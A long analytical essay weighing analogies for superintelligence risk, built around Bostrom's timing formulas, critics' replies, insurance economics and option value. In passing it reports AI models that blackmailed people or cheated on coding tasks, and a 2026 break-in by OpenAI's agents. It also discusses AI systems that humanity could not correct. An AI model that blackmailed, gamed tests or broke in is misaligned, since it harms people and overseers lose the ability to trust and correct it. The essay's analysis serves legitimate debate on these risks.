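Writers were still arguing over which comparison applies in 2026. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, groups the fear of AI with failed predictions of doom. After the First World War, a British prime minister said the next war would wipe out European civilization, and in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau saw the world moving "ineluctably" toward nuclear war. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject treating it like a separate species. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a change can arrive slowly and still be completely new in kind.

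Mueller's class is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody could survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record would contain only failures even if the danger were great. A reader raised this point with taw in 2009, and taw answered that most prophets of doom had predicted famine, war or collapse, which survivors could have recorded. The record therefore suggests that people exaggerate disasters, but it is less informative about extinction. Mueller's prophets were also almost certain they were right, whereas an event correctly given a 10 percent chance fails to happen nine times out of ten.

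People who fear AI often dismiss comparisons with past cases by saying that AI is different. The newsletter post *but ai is different* (2026) argues that this makes their view impossible to refute. According to the post, they answer any obstacle by saying that a sufficiently intelligent machine would get around it, and because nobody has specified the machine in detail, they can say it differs from any past case in whatever way their argument needs. The post adds that scholars still can't agree on what ended slavery, even with full archives, so armchair predictions about an unprecedented machine should be even less reliable. *unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, though it notes that they offer some evidence, such as AI models that blackmailed people or cheated on coding tasks.

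One answer is that the charge would rule out too much. Masley (2026), in *AI safety “isn’t scientific” but that doesn’t matter much*, agrees that nobody can now test whether advanced AI threatens human existence, but argues that the same is true of forecasts of war with China and the theory of nuclear deterrence, and governments can't do without either. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies to the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who called it "completely baseless" to claim that AI will probably become smarter than us by 2030. Hattiangadi's reason was that no one can say exactly what operations a machine would perform to build a smarter one. Häggström objects that, by that standard, nobody could ever expect an invention before knowing how to build it.

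These replies show that a forecast can be worth having before anyone can test it. But saying "AI is different" is still an evasion unless the speaker explains what the difference is and why it matters. "Engineers made aircraft safe by learning from crashes, and we may not survive the first crash of a superintelligence" does explain this, so a critic can answer it by arguing that smaller failures will come first and teach us enough. The same standard applies to the speaker's own analogies. Someone who rejects the comparison with electricity because AI is unprecedented can't then rely on what humans did to the mammoths, unless they explain why that comparison holds when the others don't.

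### Where everyday comparisons stall

Arguments about insurance, surgery and roulette follow the same pattern, except that each side appeals to judgments about what to choose instead of how often things happen. Suppose Ana tells Ben that society should guard against superintelligence as a homeowner insures against fire. Ben replies that humanity is more like a heart patient who will die without an operation. Ana says it is more like Russian roulette with the gun pointed at everyone. Ben answers that surgery is the better comparison because roulette can't cure anyone, and Ana replies that surgeons at least know what they are doing.

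The conversation stalled when Ana brought up roulette. Ben's comparison included the claim that people have a lot to lose by going without superintelligence. Ana could have disputed this, but she neither accepted nor denied it, and after that they both kept changing the example.

It is a bad sign when someone answers a comparison without saying what is wrong with it, when someone repeats an old comparison unchanged after an objection, or when everyone's examples end the way they want. The surest sign is that neither person can name a fact about AI that would make them give up their comparison.

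### How to restart the argument

Ana and Ben should first state the conclusion that each comparison supports. Fire insurance supports spending money on safety, surgery supports building superintelligence, and roulette supports not building it. Only the last two conflict. Ben's first reply didn't contradict Ana, because a patient can choose surgery and still pay for a better surgeon.

Next they should list possible comparisons before looking at the verdicts. They already know what they think of roulette, so they need a rule for admitting cases that doesn't mention the verdict, such as "any choice with a 5 to 25 percent chance of death." That rule would exclude seat belts and admit roulette and risky surgery, along with some dangerous rescues and experimental drug trials that neither of them had thought of. Green and Armstrong's rule of following the highest-scoring analogy was a similar safeguard.

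They can then change one detail at a time to find which feature leads to each verdict. If the roulette player were dying and surviving the shot would somehow cure them, many people would find it reasonable to pull the trigger. The operation, in turn, would be as foolish as roulette if the heart patient were healthy. What happens to the person who refuses therefore explains much of the difference between the verdicts, though consent matters too.

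Finally, Ana and Ben should argue about that feature in the target case instead of about guns and scalpels. They could ask how many people will die without superintelligence, and how many of them ordinary medicine could save. They may still disagree, especially if only one of them counts people who haven't been born. But Ben would now have to change his mind if it turned out that ordinary medicine could cure the same diseases almost as soon.

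## What happens if no one acts

Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette lives as long as they would have anyway, while a heart patient who refuses the operation dies within months. To test an analogy's baseline, a reader can ask what happens to the person who refuses, and then whether the same would happen to people without superintelligence.

If only length of life matters, the highest risk of death worth taking is 1 − R/S, where R is the years a person has left if they refuse the gamble and S is the years they have left if it succeeds. A roulette player who has 40 years left whether they refuse or survive should accept no risk. A patient who has six months left, and would live ten years after a successful operation, could accept a risk of up to 95 percent. The plane and the taxi belong with roulette, because a person who refuses loses only a trip or five minutes.

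Bostrom argues that refusing to build superintelligent AI would not keep people safe in the way that refusing to play Russian roulette would. Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. People die at a rate of 170,000 a day, and most of those now living will be dead within a few decades. He also expects other dangers to civilization to grow as powerful technologies besides AI arrive.

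### The go/no-go rule

Bostrom first works this out for the simplest choice, launching superintelligence now or never. Launching now has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. He describes how long people live by their hazard rate, the chance per year that a living person dies. If this rate stays constant at *m*, a person can expect to live another 1/*m* years.

Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the hazard rate without superintelligence and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch. Let *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> be the quality of a year of life in each case. Never launching gives the average person *q*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub> years, adjusted for quality. Launching gives *q*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>, but only with probability 1 − *x*. So launching comes out ahead if

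*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub>·*m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*q*<sub>1</sub>·*m*<sub>0</sub>)

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, which makes *m*<sub>0</sub> 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. (World life expectancy at birth is about 73, and the median age is a little over 30.) He assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, permanently. About 0.07 percent of such people die each year, so the average person would live another 1,400 years. He also considers a much smaller success that brings only 60 years. The rule then gives these limits:

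| Years left after success | Limit if life is as good as now | Limit if life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 67% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |

When Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, several readers thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point. A larger figure would hardly change the limit, which can't go above 100 percent. A smaller figure would change it more, but it would have to be very small to rule out a launch at the catastrophe probabilities people usually quote. At a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, success only has to raise the average from 40 years to about 44 and a half to justify a launch.

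But that average depends on who gets the treatment. One reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. The average life would then lengthen by a few hours, and the limit would fall to roughly one in 80,000.

The 97 percent figure has attracted the most criticism. Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that such a risk is "acceptable." Few people want to maximize their life expectancy at any risk. As he notes in the paper, most would turn down a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, even though that gamble wouldn't change their life expectancy.

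People may also care less about years that are far off. If each year of life counts 3 percent less for every year of waiting, which is Bostrom's middle assumption, the limit falls from 97 to 44 percent. If success brings only 60 years, the same discount lowers the limit from 33 to 15 percent, which is within Hinton's range of 10 to 20 percent. One of Bostrom's later models includes this discount, makes life after success twice as good, and counts each extra year for less the more years a person already has. Under that model, if safety research makes no progress, it is best to launch at a 50 percent risk and never to launch at 80 percent.

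Someone who accepts Bostrom's setup and puts the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent will usually have to conclude that launching now is better than never launching. They need to challenge the setup to resist that conclusion.

### Is humanity the patient?

In the surgery analogy, humanity is the patient. Individual people die every day, but humanity as a whole isn't dying, and more people are born each day than die. Humanity would be as close to death as the average person in Bostrom's model only if it had a 2.5 percent chance of extinction every year, or about a 92 percent chance within a century, which Bostrom doesn't claim.

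The go/no-go rule can allow a very risky launch even when applied to the whole species. Suppose humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year without superintelligence, and a successful launch would cut that to a tenth. The rule then allows a launch with up to a 90 percent risk of extinction, because never launching would leave humanity exposed to the higher annual risk permanently. However, waiting is less dangerous for the species than for individuals. Over fifty years, humanity would run about a 5 percent risk of extinction, while the average person in Bostrom's model would have a 71 percent chance of dying.

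*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of launching AGI with the dangers humanity faces anyway. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who want to survive should accept more risk. If that is right, comparing the launch to Russian roulette understates humanity's risk from not launching, while comparing it to surgery overstates it.

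Which baseline to use therefore depends on whether future people count. On the person-affecting view, the heart patient is a fair stand-in for the old and the sick, but a rougher one for a healthy 20-year-old. On the impersonal view, the analogy leaves out most of what is at stake. As one LessWrong reader objected, a failed heart operation kills one person, while a failure with AI would kill everyone and prevent all later generations.

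Other readers complained that the person-affecting assumption determines the answer in advance. One of them, habryka, applied the same analysis to earlier generations. They were all going to die too, so by the same reasoning they should have gambled everything on even a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the rule on its own, because it would justify the same gamble for every mortal generation.

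Bostrom answered that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as his own view all things considered. He was examining one part of a complicated question, and the view might deserve some weight in a wider "moral parliament." He also thought governments behave more as if they cared only about present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive is happy. That seems right, and few people hold either of the extremes Bostrom compared.

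Philosophers ordinarily examine one view at a time. But Bostrom's paper concludes without qualification that surgery is "the appropriate analogy," when its argument supports this only for people who take the person-affecting view. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of arranging the argument so that, if critics attack the recommendation to hurry, he can say he was only working out what one view implies.

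Even the person-affecting view may not support Bostrom's conclusion. Jan Kulveit pointed out on LessWrong that people alive today want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Häggström objects on similar grounds, as someone who is alive now and cares about future generations. *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a separate forum post, counts this omission among the paper's biggest weaknesses. Bostrom replied that concern for children favors a later launch but concern for aging parents favors an earlier one. He conceded that he had set aside the wish that the world not end.

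One reader defended Bostrom by attacking the alternative. If more than 10<sup>23</sup> possible future people each count for something, the billions alive now become negligible by comparison, and the reader thought no moral view with that result deserves to be taken seriously. Giving each future person a small weight doesn't avoid the problem. Even the more modest figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives would outweigh everyone alive now if each counted for a millionth of a present life.

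One compromise is to limit the total sacrifice instead of weighing each future life. Another reader did this by rerunning Bostrom's first timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for all later generations. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 20 percent and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year, the best purely selfish choice is to launch after 8 months, with a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. The more generous people would wait 11 years and have a life expectancy of 1,008 years. A fairly modest concern for the future therefore delays the recommended launch by more than ten years.

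### Other ways to treat the disease

A heart patient told that the choice is surgery or death will probably ask about drugs. One LessWrong reader made the same point about superintelligence, calling it "a terribly false dichotomy" to suppose that we either build it or lose all hope of great improvements in medicine and government. The reader thought technology, including AI, could bring very ambitious benefits without our building anything so general and autonomous. Bostrom didn't reply to that comment.

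The objection combines two alternatives to launching now. The first is to launch later, which Bostrom's paper soon addresses by replacing "never" with a choice of date. The second is to lengthen lives some other way, which the paper examines much less. Its main results assume a constant death rate until superintelligence arrives. Bostrom considers medical progress without superintelligence only in a sensitivity check, where he changes one assumption to see how much the results change.

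Bostrom does say that such progress could matter a lot. He suggests that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because no more people would die during that wait than during a ten-year wait now. But he never estimates how likely this is. A reader complained that the paper models the progress of safety research in great detail but barely examines the one development that would, by its own account, delay the launch considerably. Bostrom responded that progress on longevity had been slow, and that even a successful treatment might be too expensive to reach most of the world. He apologized that he had "nothing numerical" to add.

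Under the go/no-go rule, a 10 percent chance that ordinary medicine will reach 1,400 years without superintelligence raises the baseline from 40 years to 176 and lowers the limit from 97 percent to roughly 87. A 50 percent chance lowers the limit to roughly 49 percent. For the limit to fall to 10 percent, ordinary medicine would have to offer nine-tenths of the years that superintelligence would. So correcting the omission doesn't justify never launching, at least for people who believe in the 1,400 years. It does much more to weaken the case for hurrying, since patients whose condition is improving can wait for a better surgeon.

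### Is it a bias to prefer things as they are?

Some people may prefer the world without superintelligence simply because it is the world they know. Psychologists call this kind of mistake status quo bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), which discusses this bias, cites a survey in which California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had reliable service, 60 percent chose to keep it, and fewer than 6 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those other customers, 58 percent chose to keep their service, and again fewer than 6 percent chose the reliable one.

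Bostrom and Ord's test asks people who oppose changing some quantity whether they would also oppose changing it in the opposite direction. They applied it to human intelligence. Many people think it would be bad to raise everyone's intelligence, even by a medically safe method, and nearly all of them would also think it bad to lower it. People who hold both views must then explain why the present level happens to be the best one. If they can't, they are probably biased toward the status quo.

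To apply the test here, one must first choose a quantity. If it is the number of deaths, most opponents of superintelligence pass easily, because they object to the gamble and would be glad to see fewer people die each day. But anyone who thinks much longer lives would be bad, and wouldn't want shorter ones either, fails the test.

If the reversal test is applied to the power of AI, opponents of more powerful AI who also wouldn't want weaker AI than today's have to explain why today's level is about right. They can answer that going further might kill everyone. Bostrom and Ord accept risk as a possible defense of the status quo if the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit, so the argument again depends on the go/no-go rule and whose lives to count. They also say that the test is less conclusive when the proposed change is very large, and a leap to superintelligence would be an extremely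 large change. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognize.

Bostrom and Ord have a second version for people who offer such defenses. In their story, a poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and everyone takes a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they ever were unless someone adds more. Hardly anyone would want to do that, which suggests that the higher intelligence was worth having all along.

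A similar story about superintelligence might begin with people who already live for 1,400 years, thanks to a machine their ancestors built. They discover a one-time 10 percent chance that the machine will kill everyone next year. They can remove the danger by dismantling it, but doing so would leave each of them only about 40 years to live. Someone who would refuse to build the machine, but would also refuse to dismantle it, seems to favor whichever situation they are in. Someone who would dismantle it can't be accused of this bias, and people who care about future generations have a good reason to dismantle it, since people with 40 years left can still have children.

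## Whether the loss can be recovered from

A homeowner whose house burns down can build another, and insurance is worth having because it pays for the new one. After human extinction, nobody would be left to rebuild. An analogy passes the recovery test if the worst outcome in the everyday case is as final as the worst outcome in the AI case.

The house insurance analogy plainly fails here, because a homeowner can recover from losing a house. The plane and operation analogies are harder to judge, because death is final for the person who dies. But engineers and surgeons learn from crashes and failed operations, and no one would be left to learn from a superintelligence that killed everyone.

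### What insurance can't do

Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance of burning down this year. An insurer would need to charge $300 to cover its average payout. The policy gives the owner money if the house burns down, when they need it most, but it doesn't make a fire any less likely.

Insurance works only if someone is there to collect the money and has something useful to spend it on. Extinction rules out both. If people survived but permanently lost control to an AI, they might still collect, but no payment would buy the control back. Even life insurance needs someone left to collect, because it pays the survivors.

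Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, studied things that money can't replace, such as family snapshots, good health or the life of a child. Someone who dislikes risk will fully insure a replaceable object if the price is fair, but will typically buy less than full cover for something irreplaceable, and may buy none. They stop buying cover once an extra dollar would help them no more after the loss than before it, which can happen long before the payout would make up for the loss. By this reasoning, a household should insure its main earner for the lost income and the funeral, but has no financial reason to insure a young child.

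Parents who insure their houses but not their children's lives don't value their children less. Cook and Graham measure the value of protecting something by what its owner would pay to avoid losing it and how much money it would take to compensate them afterwards. There may be no sum that could compensate for the loss of a life. So the fact that nobody buys insurance against extinction isn't evidence that preventing it is worth little.

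### Making the loss less likely

Courbage, Peter and colleagues, in *Prevention and Precaution*, distinguish two things people can do about a risk besides buying insurance. Self-protection makes a loss less likely, as safer wiring does for fires. Self-insurance makes the loss smaller if it happens, as a sprinkler does. The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker drew this distinction in 1972. A seat belt is self-insurance because it reduces injury in a crash but doesn't prevent the crash. Research on giving AI safe goals is self-protection. A way of shutting down a misbehaving AI before the harm spreads is self-insurance, but only self-protection helps against extinction itself.

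More cautious people don't always spend more on self-protection, as Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*. Imagine a shop owner who has $100,000 and faces a 60 percent chance of a flood that would destroy $90,000 of it. Barriers costing $5,000 would cut the chance to 50 percent. They save $9,000 on average, so an owner who cares only about averages will buy them. But if the flood comes anyway, the owner will have $5,000 left instead of $10,000. An owner who minds every halving of their wealth equally would not buy the barriers. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving* gives the general rule that greater risk aversion raises spending on self-protection only when the loss is improbable enough.

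This complication mostly disappears when the loss is extinction. In the model that Ehrlich and Becker introduced, which Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, sets out, a person with wealth *w* spends *e* on protection and risks a loss *L* with probability *p*(*e*). Their expected utility (the average value to them of how things turn out) is

*p*(*e*)·*u*(*w* − *e* − *L*) + (1 − *p*(*e*))·*u*(*w* − *e*)

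The cost *e* appears in both terms, so protection makes the bad outcome worse if it fails. But if the flood would kill the shop owner, the unspent $5,000 would be of no use to them, and the first term no longer depends on *e*. Peter describes a model of the same form for a client who pays a lawyer only if the case succeeds. In models of this form, if one person finds the protection worth its price, anyone more risk-averse will too.

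So part of the insurance comparison still holds. Homeowners are sensible to buy insurance even though it costs more than their average loss, since insurers have their own costs to cover. It can be just as sensible to pay a lot to make an unlikely catastrophe less likely. Being uninsured can even strengthen the case for prevention. Cook and Graham mention a town without fire insurance that sensibly spends $12,000 a year renting a fire engine, even though the engine prevents only one house fire a year, which would do $10,000 of damage. If the residents could pool their losses, they would do better to let the house burn and share the cost.

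A homeowner who has paid the insurance premium can stop worrying about money, but a society that has paid for AI safety research still faces whatever danger remains. The insurance comparison also doesn't show how much to spend, which takes an explicit model such as the economist Charles Jones's.

### Taking the same risk again and again

A gambler with $1,000 repeatedly bets everything on a coin landing heads, which it does 60 percent of the time. Each win doubles the money. Every bet is favorable, and the average result after ten bets is about $6,200. But the gambler has only a 0.6 percent chance of having any money left by then, because one loss leaves nothing to bet. With smaller stakes, the gambler could lose often and still come out ahead.

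Something similar may be true of releasing powerful AI models. Aaronson (2023), in *Should GPT exist?*, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02." Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development.

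Some readers took the 2 percent for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. He corrected them a few weeks later, but gave about the same figure for the danger too. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at around 2 percent. He thought it at least about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favored going ahead with extreme caution.

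Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to one release at a time. If OpenAI may take a 2 percent risk with one model, it may presumably take the same risk with the next, and so may its competitors. If each release has a probability *p* of killing everyone, and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Risk per release | Chance of surviving 35 releases | Releases until extinction is more likely than survival |
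|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 693 |
| 1% | 70% | 69 |
| 2% | 49% | 35 |
| 10% | 2.5% | 7 |

Five companies that each released four models a year would reach 35 releases in under two years. Keeping the total risk of catastrophe over those releases to 2 percent would mean allowing each release only about a 1-in-1,700 chance.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the risks from each release are independent. Perhaps the 2 percent reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether a certain kind of AI is lethal. If it is, the first release kills everyone, and if it isn't, the next 34 are safe too, so the total risk stays at 2 percent. Many releases are also small updates that add hardly any danger. But models become more capable over time, so surviving the weak ones is only limited evidence that the strong ones are safe. Häggström's arithmetic is therefore a good objection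 to accepting the same risk again with every release, but it doesn't reliably predict when extinction would come.

The surgery analogy also assumes that the risk is taken only once. A heart patient has one operation and, if it succeeds, goes home. Bostrom likewise models the launch of superintelligence as a single event, though he notes that it may actually be gradual. If a successful superintelligence protected people from later and more dangerous ones, one operation might be enough. If each new system brought its own danger, humanity would be like a patient who needs another operation every few months.

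Risks also accumulate without superintelligence. Aaronson puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century well above 2 percent even without AI, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. The formula applies to these dangers too, with years in place of releases.

### When there is no way back

People can survive a loss and still be unable to undo it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast a society should adopt a technology that might cause such losses. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, some sectors switch back, but others can't. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

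Let *Q*<sub>O</sub> and *Q*<sub>N</sub> be what a sector produces with the old and the new technology, and *g*<sub>O</sub> and *g*<sub>N</sub> the rates at which the two improve. Let *μ* be the current estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and *η* the chance that a sector gets stuck. After a disaster, a stuck sector does damage worth *δ* times its output. With a discount rate *ρ* for future output, and in the simple case where the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch once

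*Q*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > *μλη* · [*Q*<sub>O</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>) + (*δ* − 1)·*Q*<sub>N</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>)]

The left side is the immediate gain from switching, and the right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. If every sector could switch back, *η* and the right side would both be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. The planner in this model is risk-neutral, so all its caution comes from the chance that a sector cannot switch back.

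Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, so it makes sense to adopt the new technology in the least dangerous sectors first and speed up later. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the estimated chance starts at 20 percent, and half the sectors would be unable to switch back to the old technology after a disaster. After 20 years without one, the estimate falls to about 8 percent. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

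If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. By the model's formula, the first sectors switch sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones wait longer. They wait because a more capable technology also does more damage, and because a few years' delay takes away only a small part of such large long-run gains. In this model, enormous benefits are a reason for patience if the possible damage grows along with them, whereas people arguing about superintelligence often treat such benefits as a reason to hurry. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

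The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman say that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. In their model, society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that society might learn more from early use, which would favor experiments in a few sectors. The model also counts only output, so it leaves out deaths during a 40-year wait that a superintelligence might have prevented. It doesn't cover extinction either, because an economy remains after each of its disasters.

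### Failures that people can correct

This concern matters less if AI's failures are small and correctable. Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI with electricity and the internet, expect it to change society over decades, which would give people time to notice and fix problems. Aaronson also found it plausible in 2023 that AI would remain a set of tools that can't plot against anyone. AI safety would then be "broadly continuous with aviation safety and nuclear safety."

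People have so far recovered from AI failures, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, which somewhat supports the gradual view. But those systems weren't powerful enough to stop people from correcting them, and the fear is about systems that would be.

Aaronson also suggested that we should be more curious about chatbots than afraid of them until they do at least 0.001 percent of the harm we accept from cars, power saws and toasters. That rule is reasonable for toasters, because a dangerous toaster model will injure a few people before it injures thousands. But it would give no warning if the first serious accident were one we couldn't recover from. Anyone who relies on the rule for superintelligence needs a reason to expect smaller accidents first, and to expect that people will still be in charge after them.

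Slow failures aren't always correctable. In Acemoglu and Lensman's school example, chatbots might spread over many years and still be impossible to remove. Someone who expects AI to change the world gradually has answered the fear of a sudden catastrophe, but still has to show that people could reverse a gradual one.

### Can refusing be just as final?

Aaronson's example of a harmful refusal is the opposition to nuclear power. Activists in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were protecting the world from meltdowns and nuclear weapons. He argues that by making nuclear plants slow and expensive to build, they increased the world's dependence on fossil fuels and helped cause the climate crisis. One of his readers replied that many activists must have expected oil to run out soon anyway, and so couldn't have foreseen this.

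The example shows that rejecting a technology can do lasting damage. But countries that gave up nuclear power can still build reactors, even though they can't take back the carbon they emitted in the meantime. The world as a whole could also recover from the kind of disaster the activists feared, since other countries could learn from Chernobyl. The activists therefore had much less reason for caution than someone who fears extinction.

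Never building superintelligence might be a permanent loss too, if it meant giving up cures and long lives for every future generation, but few people propose this. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want an indefinite ban, seem to favor building it eventually. Later generations could reverse a ban but not a failed launch. On the impersonal view, this is a strong argument for caution, and Bostrom notes his earlier finding that even very long delays can be worthwhile in theory if they make extinction less likely.

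The argument is weaker on the person-affecting view. If a society waits 30 years and then decides that waiting was a mistake, it can still launch, but most of the people who were 80 when the wait began will have died, which is as irreversible for them as dying in a catastrophe.

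## Whether it is possible to wait, and what waiting buys

Superintelligence could be launched later, rather than now or never. A passenger who distrusts a plane can ask for an inspection and take a later flight, and a heart patient can sometimes wait for a better surgeon. Waiting helps if it makes the risk smaller or better understood, and if nobody else forces the decision in the meantime.

### The value of keeping a choice open

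Economists worked out the value of waiting while studying wilderness preservation. A government that floods a valley for a dam can't get the valley back, but one that waits can still build the dam next year. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this gives preservation an extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk, because while it waits, the government may learn how much the valley is worth. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. The OECD defines this option value (strictly, "quasi-option value") as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the action is hard to reverse, its results are uncertain, and delay brings new information.

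Suppose a successful superintelligence is worth 100, ruin is worth 0, and the world without superintelligence is worth 60. One system in five is of a dangerous kind that fails half the time, and the others never fail, so the probability of ruin is 10 percent. The developers can wait for a test that shows which kind they have built, but waiting reduces the value of the outcome by 1.

| Policy | Calculation | Value |
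|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 | 90 |
| Wait, and launch only if the system is safe | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 − 1 | 91 |
| Wait, and launch whatever the test shows | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 − 1 | 89 |

The test gains 2 on average, because one time in five it lets the developers keep a world worth 60 instead of taking a gamble worth 50. Waiting loses 1, which leaves a net gain of 1. Economists have called both numbers an option value. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that Arrow, Fisher and Henry's version is the value of learning for someone who waits, here 2, while a later version from investment theory is the net value of waiting, here 1. Developers who intend to launch whatever the test shows would do better not to wait.

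The result depends on how much the status quo is worth. If it were worth less than 50, the developers would launch even a system they knew to be dangerous, so the test would change nothing. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left without superintelligence, which is worth about 3 if 1,400 years of life count as 100. Someone who accepts those figures doesn't need this test to decide whether to launch, though they might still wait to make a dangerous system safer.

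The test also has to be accurate. If it missed half of the dangerous systems, it would gain only 1, which would exactly offset the loss from using it. If it caught all of them but wrongly condemned 3 percent of the safe ones, almost all of the net gain would disappear, because each false alarm loses 40.

### Bostrom's timing formula

Bostrom asks how long people should wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the catastrophe probability if the launch happens today, and let *t* be the number of years until launch. Safety work removes a fixed share *g* of the remaining risk each year. Written as a continuous rate, that is *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so the catastrophe probability at time *t* is *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. As in the go/no-go rule, *m*<sub>0</sub> is the hazard rate before a launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> the much lower rate after a successful one.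 The average person can then expect to live

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup> · (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>

more years. The first term is the time a person lives before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1/*m*<sub>1</sub> years that follow.

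The best moment to launch is when waiting a little longer would gain exactly as much as it loses. Write *p* for the catastrophe probability at that moment. Waiting lowers it at the rate *r*·*p*. Meanwhile people die at the rate *m*<sub>0</sub>, but only a share 1 − *p* of them would have survived the launch anyway. Those who wait also get to live through the extra time, which adds a small term, *m*<sub>1</sub>. So at the best moment

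*r*·*p* + *m*<sub>1</sub> = *m*<sub>0</sub>·(1 − *p*)

Putting *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup> in place of *p* and solving for *t* gives Bostrom's optimal delay:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best. With *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40, *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, a starting risk of 20 percent justifies a wait of about 0.7 years, and a starting risk of 50 percent justifies about 9.4 years. The table also covers other rates of progress.

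| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.8 years | 1.0 year |

Both very slow and very fast progress favor an early launch. If a 50 percent risk falls by 1 percent a year, a year's wait lowers it by only half a percentage point. During that year 2.5 percent of people die, and although half of them would have died in the launch anyway, that is still the larger loss. If the risk falls by 99 percent a year, nearly all of it is gone within twelve months and there is little left to wait for. Very long waits require a very high starting risk and slow progress. At a 99 percent risk that falls by 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 58 years. (Bostrom's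 own table gives 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, but his formula gives 31.4.)

The most startling figures are in the second column. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, it is best to launch at a 19 percent risk of killing everyone, which is slightly worse than one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. Häggström objects that, by Bostrom's calculations, it is sometimes best to launch immediately even at a 95 percent risk. This happens when safety research makes no progress, because the choice is then the simple go/no-go one, in which launching is best at any risk below 97 percent. Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk on those terms.

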